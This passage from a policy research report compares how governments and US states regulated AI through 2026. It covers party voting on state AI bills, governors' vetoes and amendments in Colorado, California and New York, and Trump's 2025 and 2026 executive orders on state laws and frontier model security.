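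| France | 1.1% | Marginal | Mistral | Opposed binding rules for models in 2023 |
| European Commission | 1.1% (EU) | About a seventeenth of the American total | A few developers, including Mistral | Dropped or delayed some rules; kept those for frontier models |
| Japan | 0.1% | Marginal | SoftBank, Fujitsu and NEC run or plan clusters | Considered penalties, then decided against them |
| Canada | 1.5% | Small, with subsidies for more | Cohere | Did not revive its AI bill |
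| South Korea | 2.0% | Major supplier of memory chips | Samsung, SK Hynix, Naver, Kakao | Adopted enforceable duties with low fines |

Growth explains the differences between governments better than it explains changes over time, but the pattern disappears if the United States is included. Of the other six governments, South Korea grew fastest and was the only one to adopt a new AI law with enforceable duties in the months after Trump's victory. However, it would rank first by chance one time in six, and France and the Commission are hardly separate cases. Japan had the weakest growth, yet it gave up only an idea that it had never adopted.

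The predictions of the competition explanation depend on how exposure is defined. If it means being far behind, Britain, France and Canada were highly exposed and the United States was not, so the United States should have turned least. If it means having a rival close behind, the United States was the most exposed and Canada should hardly have moved. Using the second definition for the United States and the first for everyone else would make all the cases fit, but choosing definitions to fit the cases is what the test should prevent.

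The industry explanation fits the two clearest cases. The United States had the largest AI industry and retreated most abruptly, and France retreated soon after gaining an AI company that the rules might have hurt. Britain fits less well, because it gave up its bill without having an independent British company at the frontier. If lacking such a company and needing foreign investors made Britain exposed to industry pressure, then countries count as exposed whether or not they have one. South Korea had large technology companies and still adopted duties, although the low fines gave those companies little reason to resist.

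People who study the EU's turn also disagree about its cause. FEPS's *EU digital policy in 2025* (2026), from a center-left think tank, calls the Digital Omnibus a direct response to the Draghi report and the new American administration. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*, from a foundation close to the German Greens, stresses lobbying by large technology companies and competition for investment. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* reports that the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI amendments by 569 votes to 45, so whatever the pressure was, it moved members well beyond the right.

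No indicator puts the governments in the right order, and even if one did, seven governments with overlapping pressures would be too few to prove much. The structural explanation therefore depends more on the reasons that ministers, officials and companies gave at the time. Fear of losing investment is the most common and specific of these reasons. It appears in the Labour source's account of the British bill, in Cédric O's warning that the AI Act could kill Mistral and in the Biden State Department's objections to the same law. It also links the three pressures, since governments wanted investment for growth, competed with one another to get it and depended on companies to provide it.

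## Do votes and bills in US states follow party lines?

US state legislators divide by party much more in which AI bills they introduce than in how they vote. Democrats introduced about twice as many AI bills as Republicans in 2025, and by July 2026 only Democratic-controlled states had passed laws on frontier models. But many Republicans voted for those laws, and in 2026 more Republican than Democratic states regulated companion chatbots.

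The effect of party is easier to isolate among US states than among countries because the states face the same national pressures, but they differ in more than party. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, counted AI bills in 43 states in 2023 and 2024 and ranked the legislatures by how "professional" they are, meaning how well they pay members, how many staff they have and how long they sit. Democrats controlled six of the ten most professional legislatures, and Republicans controlled eight of the ten least professional. The gap between New York, which introduced many AI bills, and North Dakota, which introduced only one, could therefore be due to ideology or a shortage of staff. There are exceptions in both directions. Republican Texas ranked 24th for professionalism but seventh for AI bills, while Democratic New Jersey ranked sixth for professionalism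 but 13th for AI bills.

### Votes before ChatGPT

The most detailed study of how state legislators vote on AI is *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024), though its data end in August 2022. It covers 181 AI bills from 2018 onwards, of which states enacted 27, and more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls, mostly on final passage. Two people read each bill and classed it as consumer protection if it guarded the public against misuse of AI, prohibited discrimination or promoted equal opportunity. The remaining bills were mostly about economic development, such as a Utah partnership between universities and companies.

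The study estimated that a Democrat had a 99.8 percent probability of voting yes on consumer protection bills, and a Republican 84 percent. It found no clear party difference on the other bills. The 16-point gap probably understates the division between the parties, because the model estimated the effect of ideology separately, and conservatives were less likely to vote yes. Legislative leaders also tend to avoid final votes on bills that would lose, so the most divisive proposals may be missing from the data.

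AI votes became more partisan over the period, dividing the parties less than votes on other subjects at first but more by 2022. There were only 32 roll calls over four years, so a few contentious bills could have produced this trend. The formula printed in the article also gives both a straight party-line vote and a unanimous vote a score of zero. That may be just a misprint, but it is another reason not to rely much on the trend.

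In the study, states were also less likely to adopt an AI law when unemployment or inflation was high, perhaps because legislators did not want to be associated with a technology that voters feared would take their jobs. Full Democratic control of a state made adoption more likely, but the result was only weakly significant. The governor's party and Trump's share of the vote had no clear effect.

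This is weak support for the structural explanation. Some of the laws promote AI, so a state that passed fewer of them was not necessarily doing less about safety. The inflation figure is national, so it cannot explain why one state acted and another did not in the same year. And in some of the models, legislators were more likely to vote yes when unemployment and inflation were high, the opposite of the result for adoption.

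The data end three months before the release of ChatGPT. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi called the study "already dated" and said that politicians of both parties were by then competing for AI investment and that Democrats were becoming more hesitant to regulate. For example, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, wanted to make the state a hub for data centers. This resembles the fear of losing investment that influenced governments abroad, but Parinandi was giving an impression, not reporting a finding of the study.

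### How an AI bill becomes partisan

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff use laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022 to try to explain why some early AI bills divided the parties and others did not. In their view, AI was so new that legislators had no party line to follow, so a bill's supporters were free to present it in the least divisive way. They identify four things that can set off party loyalties: how supporters define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who campaigns for and against it, and which established policy area it falls into.

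In Idaho, a Republican sponsored a bill on software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. When opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, supporters began to talk about transparency instead and dropped the requirement. The Republican-dominated legislature then passed the bill unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers had helped write it. The insurers lose business when courts release people without bail, so they wanted regulation of AI that threatened their income.

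In Illinois, bipartisan support for regulating AI in hiring weakened when the requirements expanded. In 2019 legislators of both parties agreed that employers should notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some of these employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, and a group of Republicans voted against it.

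Colorado legislators split along party lines in 2021 over insurers' use of algorithms, after insurance associations testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. The next year, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition, and some Republicans voted for it. The bill covered schools as well as the police, which made it less like an ordinary fight over criminal justice. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", meaning attaching a new issue to whichever policy area offers the best chance of success.

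Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. About 65 percent wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. The researchers therefore suspect that early agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted a mild rule to prevent a stronger one, while Democrats may have accepted it as a first step.

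This is a plausible account of how a particular bill becomes partisan, but it is weaker evidence that AI as a whole became partisan. Only about 2 percent of the invited legislators answered the survey, and none were from California or Texas. All the cases are laws that passed. The Illinois case compares a mild rule with a stronger one, so it does not show that Republicans would have rejected the mild rule in 2021. For the years after 2022, the argument relies mostly on other research and on national events, such as the renaming of the American AI Safety Institute.

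A larger survey found that the parties moved closer together after ChatGPT appeared. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16.

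Democrats were still more supportive of most specific policies, even though officials of both parties expected AI to have similar effects. The survey of state legislators also found more agreement about the risks than about what government should do. A rise in public alarm could therefore make both parties more willing to regulate without making them agree on how. On the question closest to AI safety, 72 percent of officials across the two years supported rules to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair". That wording combines several aims, so someone worried about biased hiring software could agree as readily as someone worried about engineered pathogens. The second survey also took place in mid-2023, before the retreat, and about half of the officials said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

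### Who introduces bills, and which ones pass?

*How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025), part of a Brookings series, counted 260 AI measures introduced in the 2025 state sessions. Democrats introduced 173, Republicans introduced 84, and only three were bipartisan. By 27 June, 22 had passed. Republican Texas had passed more than any other state, although New York had introduced the most.

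Democrats' lead in introducing AI bills is larger per member than in total, because Republicans hold more seats. Republicans made up 54 percent of state legislators in late 2021 and Democrats 45 percent, according to Jacobson and colleagues. If those shares were similar in 2025, Democrats introduced about two and a half times as many AI bills per member as Republicans did. Some of that gap may have little to do with AI, since Democrats control several of the legislatures with the most staff and time to write bills.

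The next Brookings study, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), tried to separate such influences by applying qualitative comparative analysis to 385 bills. This method groups states by combinations of conditions, such as high income and a Democratic governor, to find combinations that usually accompany many bills or few. It allows different combinations to lead to the same result, which Mill called plurality of causes. A regression instead estimates how much each factor adds on average.

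In the study, states introduced many bills if they had either a Democratic-leaning electorate and a young population, or high income and a Democratic governor. California, New York and Illinois had all four characteristics. States introduced few bills if their electorate leaned Republican, if their population was older and poorer, or if their population was older and their governor was Republican. Hawaii, which leans Democratic, is in the older and poorer group. Denford and colleagues conclude that some states are unwilling to regulate and others lack the means.

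Two months later, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined what had happened to the bills by October 2025 and found that party mattered much less. The two conditions most strongly associated with bills not passing were a weak business environment and a workforce with few advanced technical skills. Next was high income combined with a Democratic-leaning electorate, so some of the states that wrote the most bills had trouble passing them.

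The researchers speculate that technology companies in rich Democratic states persuade legislators to stall. That would support the view that industry power matters more than party. However, states with stronger business environments had fewer failed bills, which the researchers attribute to companies helping to improve the drafts. The study also counts pending bills as not passed. About 80 percent of the transparency bills were pending, and some may have passed later.

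Counts of AI laws also vary widely between sources. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 121 AI laws by 1 July 2025, more than five times the Brookings figure for four days earlier. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that organizations define AI bills differently. A gap that large makes any overall pass rate unreliable, though it matters less when comparing states within one dataset.

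Brennen's figures for 2026 show little difference between Democratic and Republican states in whether they passed an AI law. By 1 July, 69 percent of states where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers had enacted one that year, compared with 61 percent of states where Republicans held all three. Six of these Democratic states and eight of the Republican ones had passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products. The parties mostly worked on the same subjects separately, since only 31 percent of the year's AI laws had sponsors from both, about the same as in 2025. Brennen thinks federal policy may have encouraged the overlap, because Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws exempted child safety.

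### Are these bills about AI safety?

Most state AI bills have little to do with the risks that governments discussed at Bletchley. These are the main themes that Dawson and colleagues found in the 2025 bills:

| Theme | Introduced | Signed into law by 27 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | 53 | 0 |
| Elections | 33 | 0 |
| Transparency of generative AI | 31 | 2 |
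| Automated decisions and high-risk uses | 29 | 2 |
| Government use of AI | 22 | 4 |
| Employment | 13 | 6 |
| Health | 12 | 2 |

There is no category for frontier safety, although New York's legislature passed a frontier bill that same month. A state's record on deepfakes is poor evidence of whether it would make developers test if their models could help someone build a biological weapon. The older voting data have the same weakness. Parinandi said in the 2025 interview that states were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem" rather than as a massive risk.

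Counting all AI bills together can understate or overstate the parties' differences over safety. In 2026 the combined count makes the parties look almost equally active, although no Republican-controlled state had a frontier law by July. In earlier years it could make them look more divided over safety than they were, because many consumer-protection bills concerned discrimination, which the parties already argued about. The theory of Jacobson and colleagues gives no clear prediction for frontier bills. Catastrophic risk is a new problem with no long history of party conflict, which should make agreement easier, but enforceable duties on large companies usually divide the parties.

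### Votes on frontier bills

Votes on frontier bills are a more direct test, though there are too few of them for statistics. The California figures below come from CalMatters (2024) and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and the Illinois figures come from Capitol News Illinois.

| Bill | Chamber and date | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Senate, May 2024 | 32 | 1 |
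| California SB 1047 | Assembly, August 2024 | 48 | 15 |
| California SB 53, early version | Senate, May 2025 | 37 | 0 |
| California SB 53, final version | Assembly, September 2025 | 59 | 7 |
| California SB 53, final version | Senate, September 2025 | 29 | 8 |
| Illinois SB 315 | House, May 2026 | 110 | 0 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Senate, May 2026 | 52 | 5 |

The unanimous vote on SB 53 is less impressive than it seems because it was on an earlier version of the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) gives the 37–0 result at the top of its analysis of the September text. The Carnegie Endowment reported that the sponsor, Scott Wiener, proposed stronger transparency requirements in July, after that vote. Eight senators voted against the final version. Similarly, with the earlier Illinois hiring laws, a tougher version lost some of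 the support that a milder one had won.

SB 315 is an exception to that pattern. It requires outside audits of large frontier developers, which SB 53 does not, yet a smaller share of senators opposed it. Compromise may have helped. Illinois legislators responded to concerns from Senate Republicans and others by clarifying who could conduct the audits and how they would protect companies' confidential information. They also delayed the law by a year, to 2028. The governor signed the bill on 6 July (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026).

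These votes show that Republican legislators can support binding rules for frontier developers, but not that a Republican majority would pass them. Democrats controlled both legislatures, so Republicans could vote for a popular bill that was going to pass anyway. A majority party also decides whether to hold a vote. Republicans have at least proposed such laws. Sarah Lightner introduced one in Michigan in 2025 that included outside audits. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* lists frontier bills with added protections for children in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. None of these bills had become law by July 2026, when most legislatures had finished for the year.

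The three states with frontier laws, California, New York and Illinois, all lean Democratic. Denford and colleagues classify 23 states that way, so three states chosen at random would have about a 9 percent chance of all leaning Democratic. The pattern is weaker evidence for the role of party than that figure suggests, because the three states did not act independently and their laws share many provisions. All three also have large economies, which Parinandi and colleagues found made a state somewhat more likely to legislate on AI.

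Democratic control was not enough to secure the strictest rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding frontier bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled companies' existing practices became law. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after industry strongly opposed it. Party seems to have affected whether a state passed a frontier law, while the industry's objections helped limit what the law required.

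State legislators may also be a poor guide to their parties in Washington. Michigan Public's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026) contrasts cooperation in the states with deadlock in Congress. *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, by a journalist at the news site NOTUS, sorts 256 members by their attitudes to AI and calls the results "strikingly partisan". But the journalist admits that the method was subjective, and the House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2. Still, no Republican in the Illinois House voted against a kind of law that Trump's administration opposed. If Republican views caused the turn in Washington, they were more likely those of the party's national leaders than views shared by Republican legislators everywhere.

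## Which US states depart from the party pattern?

Governors depart from the party pattern more than legislatures do. Democratic governors in Colorado, California and New York vetoed or weakened AI bills that legislators of their own party had passed, and Colorado's governor also backed a federal ban on state AI laws. Republican governors in Utah and Florida defended state rules against Donald Trump's attempts to block them. A state's party predicts fairly well how strict a bill its legislators write, but it doesn't reliably predict what happens to the bill afterwards.

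### One bill in four states

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a bill that legislators tried in several states. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of Colorado's Senate, and James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, wrote identical bills on "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. According to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, developers had to document how they trained the systems and assess the risk of discrimination. Businesses using the systems had to manage that risk, review it every year, tell people when AI was making a decision about them and offer an appeal. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, and a Republican in the Texas House drafted another.

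| State | Governor | Legislature | What happened to the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Democratic | Democratic | Governor signed it in 2024; legislators delayed it in 2025 and replaced it in 2026 |
| Connecticut | Democratic | Democratic | Died in 2024 after the governor threatened a veto |
| Virginia | Republican | Democratic | Governor vetoed it in March 2025 |
| Texas | Republican | Republican | Sponsor cut it down before it passed in 2025 |

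None of the four bills took effect in its broad form. Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, said the bill would reduce jobs and investment in his state. Jared Polis, the Democrat who signed Colorado's bill, had roughly the same worry. A Democrat, Abigail Spanberger, succeeded Youngkin in January 2026, but what happened to the bills in Colorado and Connecticut suggests that a Democratic governor would not necessarily have accepted Virginia's either.

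Like most state AI bills, these had little to do with severe risks, but they show whether politicians will put costly duties on AI companies.

### Colorado

Polis, who had started internet companies in the 1990s, disliked the bill from the beginning. His administration urged Rodriguez to have it create a task force instead. When he signed it in May 2024, he wrote that he did so "with reservations", warned of a "complex compliance regime", and asked legislators to amend it before it took effect in February 2026. The state attorney general's office, by contrast, told legislators that the bill had too few guardrails.

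A year later, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Polis supported it, though he wanted it to last only "several years", according to KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025). Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, joined 39 counterparts from both parties in opposing it. But Weiser also wanted to delay Colorado's own law, which he thought needed work.

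Polis got his delay in August 2025, at a special session called mainly to close a $750 million shortfall in the state budget. The Colorado Sun (2025) attributes the shortfall to the federal tax law that Republicans passed in July. Polis's order calling the session also asked legislators to consider the AI law's "fiscal and implementation impacts", according to the National Law Review. The budget was a weak reason for changing the AI law. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* reports official estimates that running the law would cost the state between $2.5 million and $6 million a year, less than 1 percent of the shortfall.

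Industry played a more obvious part. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* reports that more than 150 lobbyists were at the session. Rodriguez thought he had a deal between technology companies and consumer advocates, but it collapsed overnight, and he settled for moving the law's start date to the end of June 2026. The delay passed the House by 48 votes to 14 and the Senate by 29 to 3. All but two of the members who voted no were Democrats, whereas most opponents of the original law had been Republicans. Democrats were now arguing among themselves, and some complained that the technology lobby was bullying them.

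In May 2026 legislators replaced the law, with the House voting 57 to 6 (PPC Land, 2026). Companies no longer have to run risk-management programs or assess their systems' impact, but they still have to tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Someone who receives an unfavorable decision can get an explanation within 30 days, correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, if that is commercially reasonable. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said the first "was pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

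The federal government was also pressing Colorado by then. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to stop the original law on 9 April, and the Trump administration joined the case on 24 April. This pressure may have added urgency, but it cannot have started the retreat, because Polis had asked for changes on the day he signed the law, when Joe Biden was president. The June start date would have forced legislators to decide that spring anyway. Polis's own stated reason, quoted in Route Fifty's *Polis tells Colorado lawmakers to go easy on tech regulations* (2026), was that technology is "a very important sector for growth".

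The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, and the state's draft rules still had that date in October 2026. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve more months. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

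### California's two decisions

Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed one frontier AI bill on 29 September 2024 and signed another exactly a year later. State senator Scott Wiener sponsored both. Because the governor, the sponsor and the local industry stayed the same, the comparison comes close to Mill's method of difference, although the federal administration changed between the two decisions.

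Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after heavy industry lobbying, according to *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). The bill would have made companies run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it would have created a state board to oversee them. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost instead of their danger. He argued that it would have imposed strict standards on harmless uses of a large model and could have missed a smaller model that was just as dangerous. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

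SB 53, which Newsom signed, requires companies to publish and follow a safety plan but lets them choose the measures in it. It also protects employees who report serious dangers and starts work on a public computing cluster for researchers. Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 can't be the whole explanation for the change, because SB 53 also singles out models by size, in this case those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A more likely reason is that SB 53 left out the compulsory tests and the board, and instead required transparency, much of which companies already provided.

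Federal policy gave Newsom another reason to sign. In 2024 he had pointed to forthcoming guidance from the US AI Safety Institute. By the time SB 53 reached him, the Trump administration had renamed the institute and Congress had come close to banning state AI laws. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California blamed "the failure of the federal government" to pass a sensible AI policy. Saying so offered some party advantage, but Newsom had already written under Biden that California might need to act alone if Congress did not act.

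### New York starts from California's text

In New York, a Democratic governor weakened an AI safety bill without vetoing it. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was stricter than California's SB 53, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing nearly all of it with the wording of SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors negotiated some of their provisions back. Hochul signed the original bill in December on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the texts.

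| | New York's original act | New York's amended act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for which companies have the main duties | Spending on computing | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releasing models with an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
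| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

The change from a spending test to a revenue test matters because some developers of advanced models have raised billions from investors but earn little. City & State New York notes that the original test would also have covered more Chinese companies.

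New York kept a shorter reporting deadline. It is creating an office with broad power to write further rules, so the law could become stricter without another vote. Developers will pay a fee toward the regulator's costs. Colorado could presumably have charged a similar fee, which is another reason to doubt that its budget had much effect on its decision. New York's amended act takes effect in January 2027.

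### Does the location of AI companies explain the softer laws?

If politicians protect the companies in their own state, California should have the weakest law or none. Newsom's office says that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California. It also says that the state had 15.7 percent of American AI job postings in 2024, against 8.8 percent in Texas and 5.8 percent in New York, and that more than half of the world's venture capital for AI start-ups went to the San Francisco Bay Area. Newsom had also cited the 32 companies in his veto message. Because the same figure accompanied a veto one year and a signature the next, it explains little about his decisions by itself.

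Location does seem to affect what a law contains. California's developers won changes to SB 53 before it passed, and Hochul then used the resulting text to weaken New York's bill, so companies' influence in California also shaped New York's law. Illinois, with a much smaller share of the industry, later adopted the compulsory audits that New York had dropped. The three laws are too few, and too dependent on one another, to prove a pattern, but their order is the one the theory predicts.

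Colorado does not fit, because it gave up more than California did even though none of the leading frontier developers is based there. Polis was worried about companies that might start up, expand or leave. A developer in San Francisco would have to leave its researchers and investors behind to escape California's law, but a company deciding where to open its next office can choose a city other than Denver. This difference fits Hacker and Pierson's view of business power.

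Moving may not help a frontier developer much. New York's act covers models that companies build or deploy in the state, so a company that moved to Texas would still have to comply if it wanted customers in New York. A state with a big enough market can therefore regulate with less fear of driving companies out, provided that compliance costs them little. This seems to best explain why California still legislated. It had both the companies and the customers, and by 2025 it had a bill that the companies could accept.

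### Republican states that regulated

Utah passed its AI law in March 2024, two months before Colorado. The law requires businesses to disclose when people are dealing with generative AI if they ask, and requires members of regulated professions, such as doctors, to disclose it without being asked. It also set up an office where companies can test products under lighter rules. In 2025 Utah added protections for people who use mental health chatbots.

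Texas, like Colorado, retreated from broad AI rules after business objections, but it did so before its law passed. The Republican legislator Giovanni Capriglione first proposed broad duties for high-risk systems, then replaced them with a short list of prohibitions. The law, which took effect in January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate illegally. Because the law requires intent, an employer whose software accidentally marks down women has not broken it. Texas has a Republican government and the second-largest share of AI job postings. Either could explain the mild law, so we can't tell from this case whether party or industry mattered more.

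In December 2025 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed parental controls for children's chatbots, limits on insurers' use of AI, and protections for communities near data centers. The state Senate approved an AI bill in early 2026, but the House let the regular session end without passing it. Republicans controlled both chambers, so party cannot explain why they acted differently.

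These rules mostly protect children and consumers. A Republican in Utah's legislature proposed duties for frontier developers in 2026, but the White House lobbied against the bill and it failed. Republican states are therefore evidence against the idea that their party opposes AI regulation in general, but weaker evidence against the idea that it opposes binding rules for frontier models.

Public opinion may explain some of this. In national polls, majorities of both parties' voters have favored regulating AI, which gives a Republican governor a reason to take up the subject. But opinion that is similar everywhere cannot explain why Colorado weakened its law while Illinois was passing one. Public opinion better explains which AI issues states chose to address, because parents can object to what a chatbot tells a child without any technical knowledge.

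### The Senate votes 99 to 1

Congressional Republicans tried to block state AI laws in May 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium on them as part of a large package of tax and spending cuts. The vote was a poor measure of members' views on AI, because a Republican who opposed the moratorium would have had to vote against the whole package.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, partly to satisfy a rule that limits such packages to budget matters. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop it. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten it to five years, with exceptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses, which matter to the music business in Nashville. Blackburn then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

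That count exaggerates the agreement. Cruz voted to remove his own provision once the compromise had collapsed, and many Republicans who joined him would have accepted a different version. The governors' letter and Blackburn's withdrawal are better evidence of a division among Republicans. Some saw state rules as a threat to American companies and the race with China, while others wanted to defend the powers of states, protect children or restrain large technology companies. Blackburn's home state also had an industry that feared AI, so not all industry pressure favored deregulation.

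Republican leaders tried again that November to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). PYMNTS reported a plan to put the moratorium in the annual defense bill. More than 200 state legislators wrote to oppose it, and congressional leaders left it out. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, but they had now failed twice to pass one of the White House's main AI policies.

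### Trump's order of December 2025

Trump turned to an executive order, which needs no votes, and signed it on 11 December 2025. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", told the Commerce Department to list problematic laws, and threatened to withhold broadband and other grants from states that had them. The White House said it would not target laws against fraud or laws protecting consumers and children. Those exceptions covered much of what Republican states were doing.

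An order like this does not cancel any state law, because that takes Congress or a court. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later (date from Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and ABC News found Republicans among the sponsors.

Colorado's AI law was the only state law that Trump named in the order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). When the Justice Department (2026) joined xAI's lawsuit, it accused Colorado of forcing models to "promote ideological bias". It objected that the law prohibited discrimination but exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity. ABC News reported in June that the White House had given no sign of enforcing the order in court. The Colorado case seems to contradict that report,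 unless joining a company's lawsuit does not count as enforcing the order.

The order targeted Colorado's law but did not treat California's frontier law the same way, though California's has far more to do with AI safety. This suggests that party ideology mattered most where a state law touched an older dispute over race and discrimination. A Democratic president worried about the AI industry's costs could also have criticized Colorado's law, as a Democratic governor did, but would have been very unlikely to do so on the grounds the Justice Department chose.

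Neither party has since united behind preemption. In June 2026, House members from both parties proposed blocking state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Leading members of both parties attacked the draft within days. In November, the National Governors Association published principles from a council led by two Democrats and by Republicans Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah. They want independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and they urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘Humans must stay in control’*). Braun and Cox thus wanted the kind of outside review that Hochul had removed from New York's law eight months earlier.

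## Did governments return to safety in 2026 without changing party?

They did in part. During 2026 the Republican administration in Washington and the Labour government in London both did more about the dangers of frontier AI than they had in 2025. They relied on speeches, testing and agreements with companies. By early December neither national government had legally required frontier developers to test their models or report failures. Neither party politics nor structural pressure explains this partial return well, because the ruling parties had not changed and the economic pressures had not eased.

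The movement was recent. In February, governments in New Delhi had endorsed a declaration that did not contain the word "risk".

### The June order

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at finding software weaknesses that the company thought it too dangerous to release to the public. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, names Mythos as part of the reason the White House drafted an executive order on AI safety. According to NOTUS, officials spent several weeks trying to reconcile getting ahead of AI's disruptive effects with regulating technology companies lightly.

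Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May with executives present, but he canceled the event. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as Fortune (2026) reported. He signed a narrower version on 2 June without a ceremony.

The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals almost entirely with hacking. Trump told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide, from classified tests of cyber abilities, which systems count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a framework through which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's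 *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

All of this is voluntary, and Trump added a clause to prevent officials from using the framework to create a mandatory license or permit for new models. The order also does not cover biological weapons or loss of control, both of which worried governments at Bletchley.

Cameron called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach, while Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) concluded that Trump had put off deciding on real rules. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), places the order in line with Trump's earlier ones but also likens it to the voluntary commitments that Joe Biden's White House obtained from developers in 2023. The comparison with Biden's commitments seems the most useful, because Trump had gone back to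 the kind of arrangement Biden began with, though not to the duties in the Biden order that Trump had revoked.

### A testing framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the framework by 3 August but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. They had still not published it in September, when the network ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By 13 October they still had not, and outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

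Conner describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system, although Trump's order rules out a mandatory one. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company that wants federal contracts and goodwill may find a request hard to refuse. While the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell how much pressure developers face or whether any model has failed.

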